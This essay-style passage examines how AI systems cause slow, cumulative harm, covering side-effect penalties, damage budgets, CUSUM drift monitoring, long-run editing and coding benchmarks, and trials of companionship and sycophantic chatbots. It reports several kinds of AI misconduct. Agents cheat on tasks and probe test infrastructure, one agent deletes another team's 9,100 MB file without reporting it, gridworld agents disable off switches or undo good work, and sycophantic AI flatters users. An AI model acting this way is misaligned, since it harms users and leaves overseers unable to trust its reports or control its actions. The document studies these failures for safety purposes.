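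Researchers have also begun to give budgets to language-model agents. *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (2026) describes a system that compares the remaining budget with an estimate of how bad the worst outcomes of the next step could be. If the estimate exceeds the budget, the system rejects the step, returns to its previous state and picks another action. If the step would use up the budget exactly, the agent may take it but must then stop. Using the worst outcomes instead of the average makes sense for edits like those Laban and colleagues studied, where a few large drops caused most of the damage, but the check is only as reliable as the estimate.

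### Penalties for side effects

So far the designer has known which damage to count. An agent that carries a box across a room might also break a vase, scratch the floor or let the cat out, and nobody can list every such possibility in advance. Researchers have tried to cover them all with a general penalty for changing the world. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, write the agent's reward as

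r − β × d(s; s′)

where r is the reward for the task, d measures how far the present state s is from a baseline state s′, and β sets the weight of the penalty. What the penalty does depends heavily on the baseline.

| Baseline | What the agent compares the present with | Typical fault |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | How things were when it began | It stops other people from changing things |
| Inaction | How things would be if it had never acted | It may undo its own good work |
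| Stepwise inaction | How things would be if it had skipped its last action | It has no reason to prevent delayed harm it has already paid for |

Krakovna and colleagues demonstrated the first two faults in small grid worlds. In one, a conveyor belt carried a dish of sushi towards a hungry customer. With most starting-state penalties, the agent took the sushi off the belt to prevent the customer from eating it, because eating is irreversible. In another, the agent earned a reward for rescuing a vase from a belt that would have broken it. Under the inaction baseline, an intact vase counted as a deviation from what would have happened otherwise, so many agents collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt.

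*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced the stepwise baseline so that an agent gains nothing by reversing a change later. With this baseline, the agent is penalised only once for each change, when it makes it.

The measure of distance matters too. A simple measure depends only on whether the agent could still get back to the baseline state. Breaking one vase makes that impossible, so the penalty reaches its maximum and doesn't rise if the agent breaks another 99. This is a serious flaw when harm accumulates, because the penalty doesn't discourage any damage after the first irreversible loss. Krakovna and colleagues instead measure how much harder it has become, on average, to reach every possible state. Turner and colleagues measure how much the agent's ability to achieve a range of other goals has changed. Both penalties can keep growing as the damage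 grows.

#### When small penalties add up to the whole

Suppose nothing changes unless the agent acts, and let V be the value of everything that is still possible in a given state. Skipping an action would leave the previous state unchanged, so the stepwise penalty is the fall in V since the last step. If V never rises, these penalties add up, before any discounting, to the total fall in V over the run. An agent that does damage through a thousand small actions therefore receives the same total penalty as one that does the same damage in one action.

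Designers may want a penalty to ignore tiny changes, which are often noise, but a tolerance applied to each change lets harm build up unpenalised. If the penalty ignores any change below 0.01, an agent can make a thousand changes of 0.009 each and do 9 units of damage without penalty. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (2026) has a similar gap. It helps language-model agents choose tools by adding a risk penalty of 0 for a low-risk tool, 1 for a medium-risk one and 4 for a high-risk one. The steep rise ensures that one irreversible action is penalised more than two medium-risk ones, but any number of low-risk actions adds no penalty. Applying the tolerance to the total change since the start of the run would filter out noise without creating this gap.

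A stepwise penalty can also miss delayed effects. If an agent puts a vase on a moving belt, the vase is still intact at the next step. When it later breaks, it would have done so whatever the agent did on its latest step, so the penalty is zero. Turner and colleagues calculate the size of such an error for an agent that can disable its off switch shortly before a shutdown. The simple comparison gives a penalty of 1, but the full difference between staying on and shutting down is 1/(1 − γ), or 250 at the value of γ in their experiments.

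The usual remedy is to simulate the future with and without the action and compare the two. In Turner and colleagues' planning agents, the simulation ended at the ninth time step, so it would miss damage that first appeared at the tenth. Simulating further ahead helps only if the model is accurate.

Even with a perfect forecast, an agent may have no reason to prevent harm it has set in motion. In *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) describe an agent that has to open a door to go shopping. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. Because the forecast includes the broken vase, the agent is penalised for it when it opens the door. After that, the broken vase is the expected outcome, so the agent has no reason to close the door. They recommend comparing outcomes with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing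 since the start of the run, which gives it a reason to close the door.

That brings back the agent that returns a rescued vase to the belt. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, point out that closing the door and putting back the vase both undo an earlier effect, but only the first is welcome. They conclude that no baseline yet separates the two. For an accumulating harm, the designer can partly avoid the problem by giving credit only for repairs to a specific stock. An agent that cleans up a litre of spilled oil would have the penalty for a litre removed, but it would gain nothing by undoing its task.

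Some actions do harm only in combination. An agent might use one tool to read a private file and another to open a web page. Each action is harmless alone, but together they can leak the file, because the agent can write its contents into the web address. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* acknowledges that fixed penalties for each tool miss such cases. A penalty based on the whole state would catch the leak but fall entirely on the second action. The agent would then have no reason to avoid the first, and it could end each job one step away from serious harm. Penalizing any loss of safety margin, as with the rising penalty for an uncertain threshold, gives the agent a reason to stay further from harm.

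### Faulty gauges, shared stocks and unspent budgets

Every method here depends on a numerical measure of damage. Lindner and colleagues imagine an AI system that runs a chemical plant and is penalized for the mass of waste it releases. The system has a reason to choose a reaction that produces a little toxic waste over one that produces a lot of harmless oxygen. Increasing the penalty doesn't help, because the ranking of the two reactions stays the same until the penalty is so large that the plant shuts down.

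Software measures have the same weakness. If Orlanski and colleagues' measure of erosion became part of the reward, an agent could split each large function into pieces with nine independent paths, below the measure's cut-off of ten, and leave the program just as confusing. If a measure detects only 60% of the damage, a budget of 5 units allows about 8.3 units of actual damage. A designer could correct for a constant error, but training against the measure would push the agent towards the damage that the measure misses. One safeguard is to keep a second measure out of the reward and check whether it still agrees with the first. Testers can use the same comparison to look for slow drift after release.

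When many agents add to one stock, a penalty that compares each agent's action with inaction can miss the harm they cause together. Suppose 40 agents each add one unit to a system that fails above 30. If any one of them had done nothing, the other 39 would still have caused the failure, so the penalty is zero for all 40. Giving each agent its own damage budget also fails if nobody tracks the total. A thousand copies of an agent, each with a budget of 5, can do 5,000 units of damage, and so can a single agent over a thousand runs if its budget resets each time. The budget has to apply to the stock as a whole and carry over from one run to the next.

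A company that runs all the copies can keep such an account and apply the same penalty per unit to every copy. The agents don't need to know about one another or about the threshold. This is much harder to do when the agents belong to rival companies. Barrett and Dannenberg's experiments suggest that an uncertain threshold alone will not persuade the companies to hold back, so an outside body would have to set the penalty or the limit.

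Finally, an agent that maximises reward tends to use up whatever damage budget it is given. In Castellano and colleagues' example, the agent does all five permitted units of damage every time, because it earns something for each and nothing for doing less. Replacing the budget with a fixed penalty per unit of damage may not produce moderation either. Each damaging move in the example earns 1, so the agent does no damage if the penalty is above 1, continues for as long as the run allows if it is below 1, and has no penalty that would lead it to stop at five. Lindner and colleagues warn of the same jump with side-effect penalties. A designer who gradually lowers the penalty's weight may go straight from an agent that does nothing to one that is unsafe.

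Combining a penalty for each unit of damage with a budget for total damage discourages harm for trivial gains and limits harm when gains are large. With a penalty of 0.5 and a budget of 5, an agent would pass up a move that does one unit of damage and earns 0.2, accept one that does the same damage and earns 3, and stop at five units however much more it could gain. The budget should also be some way below the threshold, because an agent that routinely uses its whole budget would otherwise keep the system close to tipping. A lake in that state can turn green after a small spill.

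## Testing AI systems for slow damage

A damage budget is useful only if someone measures the damage, and most tests of AI systems are poorly suited to that. A reviewer might sample a few hundred replies, find none that breaks the rules, and conclude that people can safely use the system every day for months. Li and colleagues call this mistake trajectory neglect, which means underestimating harms that depend on a whole history of use, because safety work concentrates on vivid catastrophes, single outputs and identifiable incidents.

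The reviewer's conclusion could be wrong because the sample is small. If 1% of all replies were bad, a sample of 300 would still include none about 5% of the time, and a million replies would include about 10,000 bad ones. A larger sample would reduce this risk, but it would not reveal harm that accumulates from replies that are each acceptable.

Li and colleagues say people miss slow harm because it is hard to attribute and measure, no single moment draws attention to it, and an organisation can more easily assign a team to a failure with a clear record than to a suspicion that takes months to check. An average over all users can also hide a group that is doing badly, but searching many small groups for harm can produce false findings.

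These difficulties do not show that slow harm is common. Li and colleagues point out that advice is often meant to change people. A user who has become more confident after three months may have had good advice. The tester therefore has to say before the study starts which changes would count as harm.

### From a rate per run to a total

The simplest case is a failure that is rare in any one run but recurs across many runs. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests launched in December 2026, includes the share of runs in which AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared store. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using, then finished without filing a report.

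If every run has the same chance p of cheating, independently of the others, the chance of at least one case in n runs is

1 − (1 − p)^n

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, 0.8%. Over 100 runs, that gives 1 − 0.992^100, or about 55%.

| Model | Cheating rate | At least one case in 10 runs | In 50 runs | In 100 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 8% | 33% | 55% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% | 34% | 88% | 98% |
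| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | 57% | 98% | over 99.9% |

Real runs are unlikely to be so uniform. Gray Swan's rate is an average over 25 scenarios, and 0.8% would also fit an agent that cheats in 20% of runs in one scenario and never in the other 24. If 25 companies each used the agent for a different one of those jobs, then after 100 runs apiece, one would have seen about 20 cases of cheating and the rest none. The chance that a given company sees any cheating would be 4%, compared with 55% with a uniform rate.

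The expected number of cases is 0.8 per 100 runs, whether or not the runs are independent. The important figure is the chance of at least one case for a single-event harm, but the expected total damage for an accumulating one. That total is the number of runs multiplied by the rate of cases and the average damage per case. Independence does not change it, but does affect how the damage is spread and how many users find out about it.

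The rate is also uncertain. Faisal gives a range of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5, which scored 4.1%, so the chance of at least one case in 20 runs could be anywhere from 21% to 80%. Small changes in the rate are hard to detect. A tester needs nearly 1,500 runs of each version to tell a rate of 0.8% from one of 1.6% with a gap of two standard errors.

Test conditions can change the rate much more than that. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions and audited all 1,518 runs. Cheating fell from 33.0% with the ordinary instructions to 8.5% with the strictest, which listed forbidden behaviour and warned that cheating meant automatic failure, though four models cheated more when told not to. Some of the remaining cheating moved from searching the web for answers to probing the test's infrastructure, so monitoring only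 web searches would have overstated the improvement.

UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, uses a language model to look for cheating in long runs, and treats the results as lower bounds because monitors can miss cases. If a monitor detected cheating in 0.8% of runs but missed half of all cases, the true rate would be 1.6%, and the chance of at least one case in 100 runs would be 80%.

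### When every comparison looks acceptable

Counting failures works when each one is recognisable, but slow damage can also come from steps that look harmless even when examined one by one.

In 1990, the philosopher Warren Quinn described an extreme case known as the self-torturer. A man wears a medical device that sends an electric current through his body. Its dial runs from 0 (off) to 1,000, and he cannot feel any difference between adjacent settings. Each week he may turn the dial up one step for $10,000, but he may never turn it back. The offer looks good every time, since he gets the money and feels no worse. If he always accepts, he ends up with $10 million and so much pain that he would gladly give up the money to return to zero.

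Quinn answered that the man should choose a reasonable stopping point before he begins and keep to it, even though one more step will still look attractive when he gets there. A damage budget likewise holds an AI agent to a stopping point set in advance.

Small declines can also accumulate across software releases. Suppose a model completes 80% of a fixed set of 1,000 tasks, and each new version completes one percentage point fewer. After twenty new versions, the model completes only 60%. A drop between two versions has to reach about 3.6 points to stand out from chance, so a tester who compares each version only with the previous one will usually miss the decline.

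The developer has an advantage over Quinn's patient because a one-point fall is measurable in principle, but detecting it between neighbouring versions would take about 13,000 tasks per version. Telling the twentieth successor from the original takes only 40 tasks per version. If the developer used the original 1,000 tasks and compared each version with the first, the decline would begin to show at about the fourth version.

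People's idea of what is normal can shift in the same way. In 1995 the fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly called this the shifting baseline syndrome, because each generation in his field tended to judge losses against the stocks they had known at the start of their careers. *Informing the Boiling Frog* describes the same worry about climate change, that warming may never seem alarming to people if they reset their sense of normal every few years.

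*Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change* (2025) reports experiments with 799 participants that tested whether a yes-or-no record of a lake freezing makes gradual warming easier to see. The researchers ran them after noticing that a lake in Princeton, New Jersey, no longer froze hard enough for skating, and that residents felt the loss even though the town had escaped dramatic weather. Some participants saw a graph of a town's winter temperatures, and others saw whether its lake had frozen each year. The researchers matched the strength of the trend in the two sets of data.

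People who saw the freezing record rated the impact of climate change 0.40 standard deviations higher (95% confidence interval 0.26 to 0.54) than people who saw temperatures. A randomly chosen person from the first group would give a higher rating than a randomly chosen person from the second about 61% of the time. The first group also thought the temperature had changed more, although they had not seen any temperatures.

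In a follow-up with 398 people, those who saw the freezing record were more likely to report a sudden shift and agreed more closely on when it happened. The researchers call this an illusion because the change was gradual. Their experiments measured what people perceived, and it is still unknown whether that perception would lead them to act.

A developer could use the same device by reporting whether each version of a system can still complete a particular old task. That might get a manager's attention, but it would be a poor way to investigate the decline. A yes-or-no record leaves out the size of each change, so the developer might look for one bad release when twenty releases had each made the system slightly worse.

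### Adding up small deviations

Statisticians have a better tool for detecting such declines. In 1954 the British statistician E. S. Page published the cumulative sum method, or CUSUM, which manufacturers use to detect small shifts in a production process. It works as follows:

1. Measure the system while it is working normally, and calculate the mean and standard deviation of the readings.
2. Convert each new reading into z, the number of standard deviations by which it exceeds that mean.
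3. Subtract an allowance k from z and add the result to a running total. If the total falls below zero, set it back to zero.
4. Raise an alarm when the total exceeds a limit h.

In symbols, the running total is

C(t) = max(0, C(t−1) + z(t) − k)

The allowance is usually half the shift the tester wants to detect, so k = 0.5 suits a shift of one standard deviation. A common limit is h = 5. A second total, with the sign of z reversed, detects shifts in the other direction.

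For example, suppose an AI system normally makes errors in 10% of its weekly test jobs, with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. Its error rate then rises slightly:

| Week | Error rate | z | z − 0.5 | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.0% | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 2 | 12.4% | 1.2 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 3 | 11.6% | 0.8 | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 13.0% | 1.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| 5 | 10.6% | 0.3 | −0.2 | 1.8 |
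| 6 | 13.8% | 1.9 | 1.4 | 3.2 |
| 7 | 12.2% | 1.1 | 0.6 | 3.8 |
| 8 | 12.8% | 1.4 | 0.9 | 4.7 |
| 9 | 11.8% | 0.9 | 0.4 | 5.1 |

The total passes 5 in week 9. The usual test of single readings raises an alarm only at three standard deviations from the mean, here 16%, and no week came close. The total also gives a rough date for the change, because it was last at zero in week 1 and the rise probably began soon afterwards.

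If the readings are independent and normally distributed, the two tests take the following number of readings, on average, to raise an alarm:

| Shift in the mean | CUSUM (k = 0.5, h = 5) | Single readings (three standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| None (false alarm) | 465 | 370 |
| 0.5 standard deviations | 38 | 155 |
| 1 standard deviation | 10 | 44 |
| 2 standard deviations | 4.0 | 6.3 |
| 3 standard deviations | 2.6 | 2.0 |

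With weekly readings, CUSUM detects a shift of one standard deviation in about ten weeks, while the single-reading test takes about ten months. CUSUM also gives slightly fewer false alarms, about one every nine years instead of one every seven. The single-reading test is faster only for large jumps. Testers who expect both small shifts and large jumps can run both tests if they accept a few more false alarms.

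False alarms become more frequent when testers track many measures at once. With 100 independent measures and weekly readings, CUSUM would give a false alarm about every four or five weeks. False alarms are also more frequent than the table shows when consecutive readings resemble each other, as they do in a system near a tipping point.

A shifting baseline can make the method miss a gradual rise in errors. Suppose the error rate rises by 0.01 standard deviations per reading, and the tester keeps recalculating the mean from the last ten readings. Each new reading is then only 0.055 standard deviations above that mean on average, far less than the allowance of 0.5. After 300 readings the error rate has risen by three standard deviations, probably without the rise triggering an alarm. Replacing the AI model that grades the answers can also hide a rise, because old and new scores may no longer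 be comparable.

### Damage over long runs

Recent experiments have followed AI systems through long sequences of work. The experiments' results depend partly on how damage passes from one step to the next.

DELEGATE-52, a document-editing test by Laban and colleagues, uses 310 sets of real documents from 52 fields, including accounting, crystallography and music notation. One task is to split a charity's ledger into separate files by type of expense, then merge them back in date order. Each edit is a new session in which the model gets the current files but not the original, so mistakes carry over in the files and the model has little chance of repairing them.

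OpenAI's GPT 5.4 kept 94.3% of the content after the first pair of edits. If each later pair had kept the same share of what was left, almost everything would have gone by the hundredth edit. The actual loss was much smaller:

| Edits | Content left if losses compounded at the first rate | Content actually left |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 75% | 80% |
| 20 | 56% | 73% |
| 50 | 23% | 66% |
| 100 | 5% | 59% |

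The decline slowed but had not levelled off after 100 edits. One likely reason for the slowing is that some documents are much more fragile than others. In the first pair of edits, 13.9% of GPT 5.4's runs lost at least ten points, and after 20 edits, 55% had lost that much in a single pair. If every pair had carried an equal and independent risk, the share after 20 edits would have been 78%. Fragile content may also disappear early, leaving material that the model handles more reliably.

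A short test can overstate the long-run damage and rank models wrongly. After two edits, GPT 5 kept 91.5% and Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 kept 91.1%, but after 20 they kept 48.3% and 64.1%. Document length also mattered more as the edits went on. For GPT 5.4, each extra thousand tokens (word fragments) lowered the score by about 0.7 points after two edits and 3.6 points after 20.

The damage that remained with better models was harder to find. Weaker models mostly deleted content, which a tester can often detect by counting entries, while the strongest mostly corrupted it, leaving entries in place with the wrong contents. General measures of similarity, including judgments by GPT 5.4, accounted for at most a quarter of the variation in the scores. Laban and colleagues therefore wrote a separate comparison program for each field.

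The damage did level off in a smaller experiment with images. Nine image-editing models did most of their damage within the first eight edits, and even the best finished with scores of about 30%. The damage may have levelled off because little of the original was left.

Models are improving quickly on this test. GPT 4o kept 14.7% after 20 edits, while GPT 5.4, released 16 months later, kept 71.5%. Developers have since released newer models, so these figures are more useful for understanding how damage develops than for estimating how much damage current models do.

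#### Code that agents extend themselves

*SlopCodeBench*, the test by Orlanski and colleagues, helps to separate new damage from old. Its problems have a total of 196 stages. At each stage the agent sees its existing code and the new specification, but not the tests or any record of its earlier work. A strict pass requires the program to meet every requirement so far, while an isolated pass requires it to meet only those of the new stage. In the minimal model's terms, the isolated score comes closer to measuring the latest load, and the strict score comes closer to measuring the stock.

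GPT 5.5, the best of the 15 models, got the new work right in 28.1% of stages (an isolated pass), but in only 14.8% did everything from earlier stages also work (a strict pass). Something from an earlier stage therefore did not work in almost half the stages where its new work was correct. No model completed any problem without failing a test along the way.

Across the models, the share of stages that passed the core-feature tests fell from 64.6% at the start of a problem to 35.5% at the end. The cost per stage more than doubled, and the average number of overly complex functions rose from 3.6 to 23.7. Later stages may also be harder in themselves, so accumulated damage may not explain the whole fall. To measure how much it explains, researchers could give some agents sound code at a late stage and compare them with agents that had to use their own. Orlanski and colleagues also cite EvoClaw,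 a test by Deng and colleagues with 98 linked milestones, where pass rates fell from 80% to 38%.

Human code deteriorates too, but less often: structural erosion rose in 53% of the histories of 473 open-source projects, compared with 77% of the agents' runs. Erosion also grew about five times as fast per step in the agents' code, but this figure is hard to interpret because a step was a whole new stage for an agent and the gap between two sampled revisions for a human project. Overall, the agents' code was twice as eroded.

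Code improved between the first stage and the last in one case, when GPT 5.4 was given a prompt that listed bad habits to avoid. The other two models given this prompt did not show the same improvement. The prompt also lowered strict pass rates by an average of 2.4 percentage points across the three models.

#### Conversations and long-running agents

In a long conversation, a model's earlier mistakes stay in the text it uses to write its next reply. *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban et al., 2025) tested models on tasks given either in a single message or piece by piece over several turns. Performance was 39% lower on average when tasks came in pieces, partly because models guessed too early and then relied on their wrong guesses. Putting all the pieces into one message restored most of the performance. A user can therefore undo much of this damage by starting a new conversation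 with all the information in one message, though that would not repair a corrupted file.

Drift in conversation can also level off by itself. In *Drift No More?*, another 2025 paper, Dongre and colleagues measured how far a model's word predictions diverged from those of a reference model that kept to the original goal. The gap settled around a stable level, and reminders of the goal reduced it. The minimal model also levels off when the recovery rate is above zero.

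Agents that work alone have no user to remind them of their instructions. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that could work on one problem for very long periods. The company found that its models retained instructions less well on long runs, and that training them to retain instructions helped the model keep behaving as intended. During limited internal use, the model had also taken steps that looked acceptable individually but led to outcomes nobody would have approved.

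OpenAI's existing tests had missed these failures. The company paused access, built new tests from the incidents and added a monitor that reviews the whole run and can stop it. When OpenAI replayed a small set of past incidents, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and the company judged all the ones they missed to be low-severity. But the safeguards were a response to incidents of this kind, so the replays are weak evidence of how they would handle unfamiliar ones.

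### What longer tests would involve

Li and colleagues propose matching a test's length and form to the suspected harm. One disclosure may be enough to investigate a privacy leak, but testing for excessive reassurance requires a series of exchanges in which each reply can influence the user's next request. Testers could vary the order in which a user reveals things, the pauses between sessions, the memory settings and how often the user disagrees. They could then check whether the assistant becomes more certain about an unresolved question, or brings up a user's weakness in an unrelated conversation.

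Simulated users are enough for these checks because the checks concern the assistant's behaviour. Showing that a person would become dependent or distressed requires studies of real users. Li and colleagues also want developers to test the product as people will use it, with its actual memory and instructions, and to state which patterns of use and what length of time their evidence covers.

A remedy has to fit the problem too. An assistant that keeps confirming one side of a quarrel could leave the question open and suggest other explanations, while one that has stored a false assumption could ask the user to correct it. Limiting the length of conversations would not fix either problem. Remedies can also backfire. Li and colleagues cite research in which exposure to opposing political views increased polarisation, and an assistant that argued with anyone who repeated themselves might likewise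 do more harm than good.

The main objection to long studies is that they are expensive and could delay useful products. Li and colleagues reply that the amount of evidence required should depend on the product's role, so a tool for one isolated task would need much less testing than a permanent personal adviser. Developers could meanwhile use safeguards that are easy to reverse. Basing the requirement on a product's role is reasonable when its purpose is clear, but a general assistant's role may vary by user, from checking spelling to acting as a confidant.

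A developer may also replace a model before a three-month study of it ends. Gray Swan's tracker lists reports on five models dated between 10 and 18 November 2026 alone. Studies of a lasting feature, such as memory or a tendency to agree, would stay useful for longer. Li and colleagues suggest comparing versions of a system that differ in one such feature but are otherwise similar.

Surveillance is a harder problem because detecting a pattern in a user's conversations may require a long and intimate record of them. Li and colleagues recommend collecting as little data as possible, asking for consent, limiting how long the data is kept and giving users control over it. They warn against building a full psychological profile in the name of safety.

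CUSUM could help here, since it needs only the latest reading and the previous total. A monitor could score each session, update the total and delete the conversation. But a running score of how dependent someone seems is also sensitive data. And once the conversations are deleted, neither the user nor the developer can check whether an alarm was justified.

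## What studies of repeated AI use have measured in people

Most randomised trials of repeated chatbot use last a month or less, and the few longer studies usually lack random assignment. To show that an effect accumulates, researchers have to measure the same outcome several times, both in people who use the AI and in a comparison group, and find that the gap between them widens. Many studies measure only once before and once after the period of use, so a gap at the end may have grown steadily or appeared in full on the first day.

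Widening gaps are also hard to detect. In *Does Personalized Nudging Wear Off?* (2026), some participants spent four weeks exercising with AI-generated images of themselves performing well. On the study's measure of wall-sit performance, they outperformed a control group by 18.1 in the first week and 31.3 in the last. The last week's advantage was statistically clear, but the increase of 13.2 had a standard error of 15.2, so the true advantage could have shrunk or more than tripled.

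### Companionship, loneliness and dependence

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial in which 981 people exchanged more than 300,000 messages with a chatbot. The researchers randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. They measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use. The first version of the paper reported some advantages of voice over text that faded with heavy use, but the updated version reports no significant effect of any assigned condition, so the trial doesn't show a gap between groups that grew over time.

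People who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, whichever group they were in. But nobody assigned the amount of use, so the heaviest users may have differed from the others to begin with. Adjusting for how people felt at the start reduces this self-selection problem but doesn't remove it, because someone whose life gets worse in the second week may also start to chat more then.

Everyone in that trial used a chatbot, so it could not compare chatting with doing something else. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) had 183 participants spend ten minutes a day for three weeks either using a companion chatbot or playing word games. The chatbot had no significant overall effect on their social health or relationships. With about 90 people in each group, a difference had to be about 0.3 standard deviations to be statistically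 significant, so the trial could easily have missed a small benefit or harm.

Li and colleagues cite research in which people who used an AI companion over a week felt less lonely just after using it. That short-term relief may be worth having, but the research does not show whether people became less lonely between conversations.

#### Liking the AI less and missing it more

The most detailed evidence on repeated use comes from Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. In their main trial, 2,028 British adults talked to an AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,506 had a single conversation and answered questions again a month later. The researchers altered the internal activity of an open model, Llama 3.1, to vary its relationship-seeking behaviour in measured steps.

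On a 100-point scale, participants rated relationship-seeking AI 11 points more engaging than relationship-avoiding AI in the first session, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. Their sadness when the week's conversations ended, which the researchers call separation distress, rose by 1.9 points a week across all the models, and faster with the relationship-seeking ones. Most of that rise came in the final week, when participants were about to lose access, so the approaching end of the study may have caused it.

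The researchers also randomly assigned the topics people discussed, and comparing these topics gave stronger evidence of accumulation. People who talked about emotional matters said they were more comfortable disclosing personal information than people who talked about politics. This gap grew from 4.2 points in the first week to 9.3 in the fourth, and a similar gap in reliance on the AI grew from 7.2 to 10.1.

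None of this had much effect on average health. After a month, the difference in emotional health between people with relationship-seeking and relationship-avoiding AI was 0.00 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05). People who discussed emotional topics ended up 0.06 standard deviations worse than those who discussed politics, apparently because the political group improved. Compared with people who had only one conversation, the emotional group had hardly changed, although that comparison was not randomised.

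Some people can do badly even when the average effect is near zero. A mean fall of 0.05 standard deviations, which is just inside the interval, could mean that everyone fell by that amount, or that one person in twenty fell by a full standard deviation and the rest did not change. Kirk and colleagues therefore sorted participants into four groups by whether their liking for the AI and their separation distress rose or fell. About 23% liked the AI less but missed it more, a pattern that resembles dependence. That share isn't alarming by itself, because about a quarter of people would land in each group if both trends were unrelated noise. The randomised comparison is more informative. For every 23 people given relationship-seeking instead of relationship-avoiding AI, about one more showed the pattern. When relationship-seeking AI was combined with emotional topics, about one more did for every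 11.

Relationship-seeking AI also raised people's intention to seek AI companionship by 5.8 points after a month of use, while a single conversation had no significant effect a month later. This difference could reflect accumulation or recency, because the two groups differed in both how often and how recently they had used the AI. One group had just finished about twenty conversations, while the other had had one conversation four weeks earlier. If each conversation's effect wore off within days, the results could look the same without any accumulation.

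### Advice from an AI that always agrees

Sycophancy is an AI's tendency to affirm whatever the user thinks. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, studied it with 1,364 US adults over three weeks. Three groups discussed personal dilemmas with an AI in 12 sessions. The AI agreed with one group, stayed neutral with another and challenged the third. A fourth group only answered surveys at the start and end.

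By the end of the three weeks, people with the sycophantic AI were nearly as inclined to take a personal problem to it as to friends and family. Their preference for friends and family was 0.37 points smaller on a seven-point scale than that of people with the neutral AI (0.19 standard deviations). This difference between the groups appeared early and persisted, which fits a quick shift better than a steady build-up. Of the ratings people gave after each session, only the feeling that the AI understood them increased over the three weeks. It increased faster with the sycophantic AI, even though the AI kept no memory of earlier conversations.

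People in the sycophantic group were also less satisfied with their real-world social interactions than people in the neutral group (5.51 versus 5.70 out of 7). The difference is 0.20 standard deviations, so a randomly chosen person from the sycophantic group would be less satisfied than one from the neutral group about 56% of the time. The researchers had preregistered this as an exploratory measure, not a main outcome.

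Compared with the neutral AI, the sycophantic one had no significant effect on time spent with other people, intellectual humility, or how well people felt others understood them. It also did not make people rate themselves more highly against the average person. The harms were no greater for people who had weaker social ties or who trusted AI more at the start.

About 16% of the people assigned to an AI did not finish all 12 sessions. Attrition can distort a trial if, for instance, the people most bothered by flattery leave. But to cancel the difference in social satisfaction, dropouts from the sycophantic group would have had to be about a full point more satisfied than dropouts from the neutral group. That seems unlikely, because the measured difference was only 0.19 points.

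The choice of topics is a bigger limitation. Ibrahim and colleagues picked situations where the user was considering something unwise, such as neglecting sleep or ending a friendship, because uncritical agreement could do the most damage there. Agreement is harmless in many ordinary conversations with AI. On the other hand, people outside a trial can choose how much flattery they get. When another 500 people tried all three styles, 54.6% wanted to continue with the sycophantic AI.

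### Doctors who get used to AI

During a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera, and AI can highlight possible growths on the screen. In 2025 Budzyń and colleagues reported that doctors at four Polish centres had become worse at finding growths without this help. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, the researchers compared 795 unassisted examinations from the three months before the centres introduced AI with 648 from the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of the earlier examinations and 22.4% of the later ones, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

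All 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies each, according to The Hospitalist. Detection rates fell more in centres that started with higher rates. That could mean more skilled doctors lost more skill, but a centre whose rate was high partly by luck would also tend to see it fall even if it had never used AI.

A before-and-after comparison cannot rule out other changes that happened at the same time, such as a different mix of patients or a heavier workload. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, gave a similar reason for caution in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025). The study also compared only two periods, so it could not show whether detection dropped immediately or was still falling after three months.

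A Norwegian trial added a third period (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*). The researchers followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before the doctors had AI, while they used it and after it was taken away. They measured the share of examinations that found a polyp at least 5 millimetres across.

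| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. After its removal, neither group differed significantly from its starting level. The patients in the last period were older and more often had symptoms, and adjusting for such differences removed almost all of the apparent lasting gain in the 36.3% figure. Three of the seven less experienced doctors also did 25 or fewer examinations in that period.

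The Norwegian trial does not refute the Polish finding. For the experienced doctors, its confidence interval still allows a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the fall in Poland. The Polish doctors also did their unassisted examinations during months when they were using AI, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. If doctors become less alert while they have AI and recover soon after losing it, both results could be right. A short dip would not show in the Norwegian averages, since most of the experienced doctors did about 100 or more examinations in the last period.

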